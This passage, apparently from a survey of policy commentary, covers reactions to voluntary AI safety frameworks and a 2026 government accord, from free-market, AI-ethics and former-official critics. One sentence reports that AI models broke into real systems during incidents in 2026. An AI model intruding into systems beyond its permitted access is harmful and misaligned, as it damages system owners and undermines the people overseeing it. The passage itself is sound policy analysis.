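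Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office" and expects incumbents to write the rules, a familiar charge of regulatory capture. His objection applies more to Amodei's proposed law than to a voluntary framework, because a voluntary framework gives officials no new power.

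Free-market writers can therefore like frameworks for the same reason that safety advocates distrust them. Hemphill and Longstreet argue in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* that governments should let industries define their own best practices. The Cato Institute praised the White House accord as flexible and said it could reveal faults before they cause harm. It particularly liked that companies could choose their own auditors, who would not need a government license. It also thought the audits would help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident if something went wrong.

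Cato supported the accord with reservations. It asked what would happen if a new developer ignored the accord, and whether a company that passed its audit could still be sued. It also feared that the president could use export controls to punish companies with little justification, and called this "ripe for abuse". Punishment of that kind would probably turn Cato against the accord, while clear legal limits on enforcement would address much of its concern.

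### Critics from AI ethics

Researchers who study AI's present effects often object to which dangers the frameworks address. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and three co-authors responded to the 2023 call for a pause, before any framework existed. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The same objection applies to most frameworks, because they focus on catastrophes.

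The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has focused on who takes part. Its director, Amba Kak, objected in July 2023 that the White House had negotiated voluntary safeguards with companies behind closed doors. She expected a wider public debate to raise issues that threatened the companies' business models and that they would not volunteer to address. Santa Clara University's *Collaborative AI Governance Arrives at the White House* gives the example of training data, which the 2023 commitments did not require companies to disclose.

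These critics disagree about whether to improve voluntary commitments or reject them. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed an earlier set but called for clear accountability and oversight by civil society. According to the Center for AI Safety, thirteen organisations that criticised the Senate's 2024 AI plan asked instead for public measures, including privacy protection and more money for enforcement agencies.

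The incidents of 2026 make it harder to call all the risks that frameworks cover speculative, since models broke into real systems. The incidents also support the ethics critics' complaint about power, because the companies ran the tests and often decided when to tell anyone. A framework that covered discrimination and labour, and gave affected people a vote on changes, would answer many of these critics' objections, while better tests for biological weapons would answer none.

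### How commentators received the accord

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued for more than self-regulation before the companies signed the accord. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar point and called the accord "deeply unimpressive", according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

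A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies criticizes the pact's wording in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire). The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers of control. A government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could prove a breach of a commitment phrased that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

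Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, said in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) that the Biden administration knew pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, so evidently not everyone who works with a developer defends self-regulation.

Aalok Mehta, who previously worked on AI policy at Google, was more hopeful. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he argued that companies need sceptical customers to trust them, and that many employees are genuinely worried because they see models before the public does. Both motives are plausible, but a company can gain customers' trust by looking safe even if it isn't.

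In the summer, AI executives suggested shared standards to the G7 governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and could enforce the resulting standards.

The accord's first audits could change minds on both sides. If an auditor published a serious failing and the company delayed a model until it had fixed the problem, critics would have to concede that a promise without penalties had some effect. Mehta's argument from trust would be much harder to defend if the auditors' findings stayed private and every launch went ahead on schedule.
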